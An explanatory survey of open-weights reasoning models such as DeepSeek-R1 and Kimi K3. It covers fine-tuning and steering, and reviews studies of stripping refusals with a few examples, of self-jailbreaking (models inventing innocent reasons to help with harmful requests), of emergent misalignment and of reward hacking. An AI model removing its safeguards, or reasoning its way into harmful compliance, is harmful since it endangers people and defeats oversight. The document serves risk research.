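# Open-weights reasoning models: what access to the weights allows, and what it means for controlling their behaviour

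## What is released, and what access to the weights adds

An open-weights model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta made the practice popular for large language models when it released Llama in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew much wider attention to it in January 2025 with R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI and Google now offer open-weights models too, although both reserve their most capable systems for controlled services, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

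When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests to downloaded copies, watch them for abuse or withdraw them if the model behaves badly, as it could if it kept the weights on its own servers. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, alter its internal computations while it runs, or edit its parameters directly.

### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and they store most of what the model has learned. After training they stay fixed.

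Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices of weights, applies fixed functions and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vectors the layers compute are called activations. The weights are the same for every question, while the activations differ for every token and exist only while the model runs.

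In most current models a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the token's vector on entry to layer $l$, and $f_l$ is the layer's computation. The running sum is called the residual stream. Every later layer takes it as input, so a change made halfway through the layers affects all the computation after that point.

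Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives an idea of the scale. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a vector of 7,168 numbers per token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the computation inside one of those layers. A router, which is a matrix of 7,168 by 896 weights, scores 896 small sub-networks called experts. Only the 16 with the highest scores process the token, along with two others that process every token. Each of the 896 experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million weights. Across the 92 layers that have these experts, that comes to about 2.72 trillion weights, nearly all of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Because of this design, called a mixture of experts, large models are listed with two sizes, the total number of parameters and the much smaller number active for any one token (104 billion in K3).

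K3 also departs from the plain sum above. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3's layers can read the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score. A technique that assumes the plain sum may therefore need adapting to work on K3.

### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before its final answer. K3 does this on every request. The user can set the effort to low, high or maximum but cannot turn the reasoning off.

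The best public account of the training comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model of 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and gave it questions whose answers a program can check: maths problems with a definite result, and coding tasks that a compiler and test cases can judge. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Simple rules then gave each answer one reward for being correct and another for placing the reasoning between the prescribed markers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each answer against the rest of its group:

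$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then shifts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero, so the scores for that question don't change the weights.

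After 10,400 such steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model began to check and revise its own work without having been given worked examples of that. The team avoided using a trained model to score answers at this stage because the model being trained can find ways to get high scores without solving the problem.

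The reward for correctness doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. Training therefore favours chains of thought that help produce correct answers, but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful records of the computation, or even readable. R1-Zero, the first version of the model, mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. When the team added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

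R1's further training began with several thousand conversational examples, followed by more reinforcement learning, a round of training on selected outputs, and a final stage that added learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained the harmlessness reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure seemed to lead to reward hacking. So at least part of R1's safety training was a late and fairly short adjustment to the same weights that encode its mathematical ability. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its protections.

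DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It used about 800,000 samples to train existing Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the steps of the project, reports the comparison that led DeepSeek to choose this method. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the distilled 32- and 70-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. Once a strong reasoning model is public, developers can make a small one with ordinary supervised training on its outputs.

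### Open weights and open source

Most of these models are not open source, though news reports often call them that. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) classify a release as merely open-weight if it leaves out the training pipeline and the datasets. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weights models. Tse and colleagues add that there is no single agreed definition of openness. On their reading, the Open Source Initiative's definition and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework both treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licences.

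Kimi K3 falls between a weights-only release and a fully open one. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published the weights with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, including attention kernels and tools for running agents at scale. The article lists no training data. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, used the looser term "open-source", while the programmer Simon Willison credited Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

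Without the training data and code, outsiders can't repeat the training from the start or look up what the model learned from. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that organisations should be careful with models whose origins nobody can fully examine. But outsiders can still change a model's behaviour by retraining it, steering its activations or editing its parameters, none of which requires the original data.

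### Three levels of access

Most users reach a model through a chat window or an API, which lets a program send text to the developer's servers and get text back. With a fine-tuning API, the user can also upload examples. The developer trains a copy of the model on them and lets the user query that copy, which stays on the developer's machines. A user who has the weights has white-box access, which means they can read and change parameters and activations as well as inputs and outputs.

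| What the user or developer can do | Chat or API | Fine-tuning API | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can train the model further | No | Yes, within the developer's rules | Yes, on any data or reward |
| User can read and change activations | No | No | Yes |
| User can edit chosen parameters | No | No | Yes |
| User can switch off outside filters | No | No | Yes |
| Developer can monitor use | Yes | Yes | No |
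| Developer can withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that several research teams have shown that models are vulnerable to tampering through fine-tuning APIs, so the arrangement in the middle column is not safe by default. But the developer can still screen the training data, refuse a job or delete the resulting model.

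Only the problem in the last row of the table has no remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weights model that OpenAI released later that year. By their count, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or passing on a copy.

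DeepSeek's own evaluation rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about that of GPT-4o in May 2024, and rated its safety considerably higher when a separate risk control system ran alongside the model. A person who downloads R1 gets only the built-in safety unless they install a comparable filter, which they can remove at any time.

White-box access has legitimate uses that an API can't support. Tse and colleagues list interpretability research (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour), independent checks of developers' claims, and running a model on sensitive data that must stay on the premises.

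### Adapters

Changing every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory, and a cheaper method exists. An adapter leaves the original matrix $W$ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, where the rank $r$ is small. With $r = 16$, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the number in $W$.

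The matrix $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in an activation $x$ to 16, $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the layer adds the result to $Wx$. The adapter can therefore change the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions, however long training lasts. This method is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation.

At 16 bits per number, this adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix it modifies, so people can share adapters as small separate files. They can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which produces a matrix of the original shape. The base model must still be loaded in full, so an adapter doesn't save that memory.

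### The main releases and the gap to closed models

| Model | Weights public | Parameters | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Weights and a paper on the training |
| R1 distilled models | January 2025 | 1.5 to 70 billion | Weights |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About 120 billion | Weights |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | Weights, technical report, some infrastructure code |

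Moonshot released the K3 weights on 27 July 2026, and they take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is under five bits per parameter, because Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit weights. The company uses its own licence, which puts conditions on large commercial hosts.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the best open-weights models had lagged the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch published that figure on 29 May 2026, before K3 came out. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months.

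The average gap is quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in Epoch's data, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, with an interval of 148 to 159, which overlaps GPT-5.5's interval of 155 to 166. The gap also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven for a test of visual and spatial reasoning (September 2026). *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that outside hosts may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

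K3's own results are just as uneven. In Moonshot's figures, it scores 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, slightly above Claude Fable 5 at 92.6. On CritPt, which tests advanced scientific problem solving, it scores 23.4 against 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outside testers found its cyber skills well behind the frontier. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a later open model of 375 billion parameters that is also weak on CritPt. A lag of four months is therefore a reasonable estimate for general capability, but probably too short for some of the skills that safety evaluators worry about most.

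### Who can use the access

The right to change the weights is of little use without a machine that has enough memory to hold them. At 16 bits per parameter, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 3 gigabytes, which an ordinary graphics card has. The 32-billion-parameter version needs 64 gigabytes, so it fits on one data-centre card, or on a good consumer card if compressed to 4 bits per parameter. R1 needs about 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter.

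*Kimi K3*, the deployment guide for vLLM, a widely used program that runs models, says K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, and several servers for real traffic. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user got it working on two servers with eight older H200 cards each, where every card had to hold 102.75 gigabytes of weights. Full retraining needs several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer must also store a gradient and other running values for each weight.

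Many people who use K3 have no white-box access to it. When the weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Their customers send text and receive text, as with a closed model.

Tse and colleagues conclude from the hardware costs that the danger of malicious modification at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right at any given time, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. Hardware costs therefore keep a given level of capability out of other actors' reach only temporarily.

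Researchers face the same costs, so most experiments use small models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1's training, lists projects that start from models of 1.5, 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, several of them R1's own distilled versions. The distilled versions learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, whereas R1 learned through reinforcement learning. They also use all their parameters for every token instead of routing it to a few experts, as the largest models do. A method that changes the behaviour of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model may not work on K3, and few research groups own the hardware to test it.

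## Experiments that retrain the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, usually far fewer than it has already learned from. It either adjusts the existing weights or trains an adapter on top of them, and the change affects every later request. No labelled part of the file holds the model's refusals or its political views, so a trainer who changes one behaviour can't be sure the others will stay the same.

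### Learning from examples and from rewards

A trainer can change a reasoning model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies a question together with a finished chain of thought and answer, and the model learns to predict that text token by token. Training reduces this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the supplied response, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1. Every token of the written reasoning is a training target, so a response of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 small corrections.

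Reinforcement learning on outcomes, the method behind R1, gives the model a score for each attempt but no reasoning to copy. The model can find ways of reasoning that no trainer would have written, but training only strengthens behaviour that it already shows at least occasionally. If it refuses a question every time, it learns nothing from that question, because all the attempts get the same score. Someone who wants a model to answer questions it always avoids will usually find it easier to write out answers for it to copy.

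### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, or gave the official position on them. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing this bias and censorship. The company named the retrained version R1 1776 and published the weights.

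In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined the distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and found that in 96% of its refusals, the model closed its chain of thought immediately after opening it. The missing reasoning was not the main cause of the refusals, since the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when they forced it to skip its reasoning.

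Perplexity's training data included full chains of thought for questions of this kind. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an account of the project from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China. The team then built a multilingual classifier to detect text on those topics and used it to select 40,000 user prompts, excluding any that contained personal information. It produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company did not disclose where the answers came from. Outsiders therefore can't check them for errors or bias.

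Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages, with human annotators and language models judging the answers for evasion. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive prompts and the retrained model censored none. It also gives figures of about 73% for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's general chat model, about 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1% for o3-mini and 0% for GPT-4o.

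The retraining seems to have reduced R1's reasoning ability very little. On three of four public benchmarks of language and mathematics, the original and retrained versions differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. That competition has 30 problems, so the drop is about a third of one problem.

Perplexity chose the topics, prompts and judges, and such choices can greatly affect the results. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger R1's censorship, and the model censored 13.4% of them, compared with 73% in Perplexity's test. The fall from 85% to zero is good evidence of a large change, but neither number is a general censorship rate.

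Microsoft provided a partial outside check when it retrained R1 itself. Its model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, describes a test of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocks. Microsoft's model answered 99.3% of them, and R1 1776 did equally well. (The card reads "blocked 99.3%", evidently a slip.) But Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse on a test of mathematical reasoning in Chinese, which Perplexity's four published benchmarks did not cover.

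Microsoft loosened some refusals and tightened others in the same project. It trained its model on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases, and added 110,000 examples about safety and when not to comply. In Microsoft's own tests, the resulting model gave fewer harmful responses than either R1 or R1 1776.

Rager and colleagues found a less expected weakness in R1 1776, which appeared when the model was compressed. Their program gets a model to name sensitive topics, then asks for help with each one and records which it refuses. They ran it on two copies of the 70-billion-parameter version, one with the weights stored at 16 bits and the other compressed to 8 bits to save memory. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, most of them politically sensitive in China, while the 16-bit copy refused none of the ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had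 tested the uncompressed model but served customers the compressed one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding to one of 256 values can undo that change, which may be why the old refusals came back. Whatever the cause, testing the published weights doesn't establish how a compressed copy will behave, and people with modest hardware run compressed copies.

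### Removing refusals, with and without the weights

The same kind of training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 on Llama-2, whose weights were public, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Ten examples were enough, and training through the API cost under $0.20. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concludes that restricting the release of weights addresses one route to the problem but does not fix the underlying weakness, which is fine-tuning itself.

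FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made a similar comparison on stronger systems in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). It fine-tuned the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1, as well as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which were then the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. It tested all four on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that records whether a model refuses and scores how specific and convincing its help is. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and refused very little. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the models answered even the prompt they refused most often several times.

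The team did not fine-tune the full 671-billion-parameter R1, although people often cite the study as a result about R1. They also used different training data for different companies' models, so the four models' scores can't be compared with each other.

The study's implications for open weights depend on why the closed models failed. Murphy and colleagues write that a simple filter on the models' outputs would have stopped their attacks on the three closed systems. The companies could have added such a filter but had not, whereas DeepSeek cannot add one to downloaded copies. Gomes is right that fine-tuning access is dangerous with or without the weights, but a company can still add a defence to its own service after a study like this one appears.

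A company can also end the service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's notice doesn't cite safety as the reason for closing the service. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026) complained that supervised training was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning to o4-mini. Customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, according to the software company Tessl (2026).

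Murphy and colleagues' 2025 comparison is becoming harder to repeat, but anyone who downloaded R1 then can still retrain it, and will be able to in 2030. Murphy and colleagues advised developers to assume that any model others can fine-tune is as dangerous as fine-tuning could make it, and to measure its abilities without relying on refusals. OpenAI did something similar when it trained gpt-oss adversarially before release.

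### Losing refusals through maths training

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning on harmless data unrelated to safety made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though by less than training on harmful examples did.

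Neither of those is a reasoning model. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied the effect of training an ordinary, safety-trained model to reason. They used the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT to compare published reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. The starting models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, while their reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%.

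The effect appeared regardless of how the developers had trained the models. The distilled R1 models and s1.1 had learned from written reasoning, others from reinforcement learning alone, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning from both. The effect also didn't require much training data, since s1.1 learned from only about 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles.

These rates probably overstate how many answers were seriously dangerous. A language model rated each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and Yong and Bach set the threshold for success at 2. They also limited every model to 500 tokens of thinking, far fewer than reasoning models often use. Even so, the rise from under 5% to at least 60% is too large for the low threshold alone to explain.

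The chains of thought show part of what went wrong. Typically, the model wrote that a request was harmful and then supplied an innocent reason for it. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in the same chain. When asked directly whether the prompts were safe, the reasoning models still classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. So forgetting what counts as harmful, the usual explanation for lost refusals in models that don't reason, does not fully explain these results.

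The researchers searched the public training data of s1.1 for phrases typical of these excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. They also measured both models' activations along a direction that separates complying from refusing. At the last token of a harmful request, the original Qwen model's activations were well on the refusing side and s1.1-7B's were on the complying side. The excuses can't be the whole cause, because part of the shift occurs before the model writes anything.

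Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the model gave an unsafe answer without any such excuse in its reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports a consistent result. When people and classifiers used the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be unsafe, the text often misled them. A simple statistical model that used the activations did significantly better. Someone checking a retrained model therefore can't rely on its written reasoning to reveal the change.

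Writing out the reasoning may itself cause some of the misalignment. Qwen3 models can answer with their thinking mode on or off, so researchers can test the same weights both ways. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models on three safety benchmarks in both modes, and the rate of misaligned responses was higher with thinking on in all twelve comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-32B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the rate was 30.2% with thinking and 4.5% without. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 19.0% with thinking and 14.5% without. Reasoning training therefore changes the weights and also adds text in which the model can reason its way to a misaligned response. Yong and Bach's comparison of published models doesn't separate these two effects.

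A developer who knows about the problem can avoid most of it. When Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, the model refused more than 95% of harmful prompts and kept its reasoning performance. This method doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. Preventing that is much harder, and is the reason for research on defences against fine-tuning.

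### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Training a model on one bad habit can produce others with no obvious connection to it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

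Other teams have since produced it in many ways, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Chua and colleagues (2025), among others, trained models on incorrect advice. Some teams used reinforcement learning in which the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward, and others used data in which every example looked innocent. The change to the weights can be tiny. An adapter of rank 1 is enough. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix discussed earlier, such an adapter would add 8,192 numbers and could move the layer's output along only one direction.

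Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the original training leaves the model with a latent "misaligned persona", which the narrow data strengthens. Another is that the model picks up the intent that the data implies. For example, code with deliberately hidden security holes suggests a programmer who is malicious in general. A third explanation is that the effect comes from properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues argue that nobody can yet choose between these explanations, because each has support from a different mix of models, data and training methods.

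They also think most studies have measured the effect badly. Researchers usually ask a model up to about fifty open questions, sometimes fewer than ten, have another model grade the answers, and report one misalignment rate. That rate changes with the questions, the grading model and the cut-off score. It can also include models that have only become incompetent. Their stricter definition requires that the prompt and the bad content both fall outside the training subject, and that the change is more than a loss of ability. It therefore excludes a model that is trained on bad medical advice and then gives more of it.

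They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test items in all. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the misalignment in the other models came from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself or the wording of the test prompts.

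Yong and Bach, by contrast, found that harmless training did a great deal of damage, but the models they tested had been trained differently. Those models had learned a new habit of working through whatever problem they were given, whereas the control models learned good answers to the same prompts in a single light pass. Harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals, and the type of training probably matters more than the absence of harmful content.

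Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways. For example, one might become deceptive and another abusive. Similarly, in earlier work, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things. A developer who checks a retrained model for one kind of misbehaviour could easily miss another. However, the team ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between individual models.

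Remedies can hide the problem. Inoculation, for example, puts an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour before the training examples, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves normally without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models with the instruction restored. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned responses 18.4% of the time after training on examples without written reasoning, but only 3.1% after training on examples with it. Qwen3-32B did not benefit from the reasoning, with a rate of 17.0% after training with it and 15% to 16% without it, compared with 1.1% for the original model. Qwen was tested with thinking switched off, so the results don't show how it behaves when it reasons, but they do show that a remedy that works on one open-weights model can fail on another.

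### From test scores to harm

Changing a model's behaviour takes few training examples. Qi and colleagues needed ten, and s1.1 was trained on about 1,000 examples of ordinary problem-solving. The retrained model can also keep most of its abilities, as R1 1776 did, but a high score on a harmfulness benchmark doesn't guarantee that it has. Murphy and colleagues produced one version of the distilled R1 that scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, which looked like their most successful attack. When they read its outputs, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that its answers had become much worse.

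StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is. Nobody in these studies followed the instructions to see if they worked, or compared them with what a determined person could find in a library. Murphy and colleagues call the evidence on real harm mixed. They say that models have already contributed to terrorism, influence campaigns and suicide, but that people have many other ways to cause the same harms. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it happens and how much damage it does remain limited.

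## Experiments that steer activations while the model reasons

Someone with white-box access can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its activations as it writes. The usual method adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at one layer. The weights don't change, and the effect stops when the program stops adding the vector, so an experimenter can compare the same model with and without it. Auditors use steering to make some safety tests more valid, while interpretability researchers use it mainly to study how models reason.

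### Computing a steering vector

The most common method is the difference of means. The experimenter collects passages in which the model shows some behaviour, along with a comparison set, and records the activations at one layer for both. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} a_j$$

Here $D_+$ is the set of passages with the behaviour, $D_-$ is the comparison set, and $a_i$ is the activation for passage $i$. As the model runs, the program replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha u$. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

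Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the average is (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) in the comparison set, the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). With $\alpha = 1$, adding the vector to an activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4), and subtracting it gives (−1, 4). The second number stays at 4 because the two sets had the same average there.

Real activations have thousands of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and the difference is rarely so clean. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common on average but keeps every average difference between them, including unwanted ones. If most of the backtracking passages came from maths questions and the comparison passages didn't, the vector would point partly towards maths.

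Researchers often use their whole dataset as the comparison set, so they don't have to find matched passages without the behaviour. In the example, if a quarter of all passages show backtracking, the overall average is (1.5, 1) and the vector is (1.5, 0). This vector is shorter than before but points the same way, and the experimenter can compensate by choosing a larger $\alpha$.

### Steering backtracking and uncertainty

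Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this method to R1's distilled models. They first compared five of these models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences per response on average, against 14.4 for the others. They also devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking (dropping one approach for another), expressing uncertainty, and testing ideas on examples.

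For the steering experiment, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, lateral thinking and probability. Three distilled models answered them: the Qwen versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the Llama version with 8 billion. GPT-4o then split each chain of thought into passages and labelled each passage by what the model was doing, such as making a deduction, recalling a fact or backtracking.

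For each behaviour and each layer, the team averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model's change of course might be determined. They then subtracted the average over the full dataset and rescaled the result to the size of a typical activation. This gave them one candidate vector per layer for each behaviour, and they still had to choose which layer to use.

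The direct way to find out is activation patching, which means changing the activation at one place, running the rest of the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Repeating this for every layer and every labelled passage takes a lot of computing. The team used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

$$\Delta L \approx u^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

$L$ measures how far the model's predictions for the next token have moved, and the gradient $\partial L / \partial a$ shows how much $L$ changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. With the vector (2, 0) and a gradient of (0.3, −0.5), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.6. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all layers.

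The estimates peaked in the middle layers. Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer with the highest estimate for each behaviour, but excluded early layers where the vectors closely resembled the representations of particular words. In the Llama model, that was layer 12 of 32 for every behaviour. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and these vectors were as large as a typical activation. A high estimate also shows only that the vector affects the next token, not that it causes backtracking.

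In a test on 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced all three. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, which makes sense, since a model often expresses doubt before changing its approach. Most of the other vectors pointed in clearly different directions.

The experiment measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, not whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show that more backtracking helps. The team also stopped every response at 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models often write much more, and the results may not hold later in a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4o both labelled the passages used to build the vectors and graded the steered outputs, so any quirk in how it identified backtracking would have affected both. The team acknowledges that some of the labels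 were wrong.

### What reasoning training adds

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction that can make a reasoning model backtrack already exists in the model it was trained from. The experiments used the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The reasoning model wrote answers to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the answers backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on the same texts and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. They got the strongest vectors from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking started, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. So whatever the vector represents seems to be present before the model writes "Wait".

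The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so they probably represented much the same thing.

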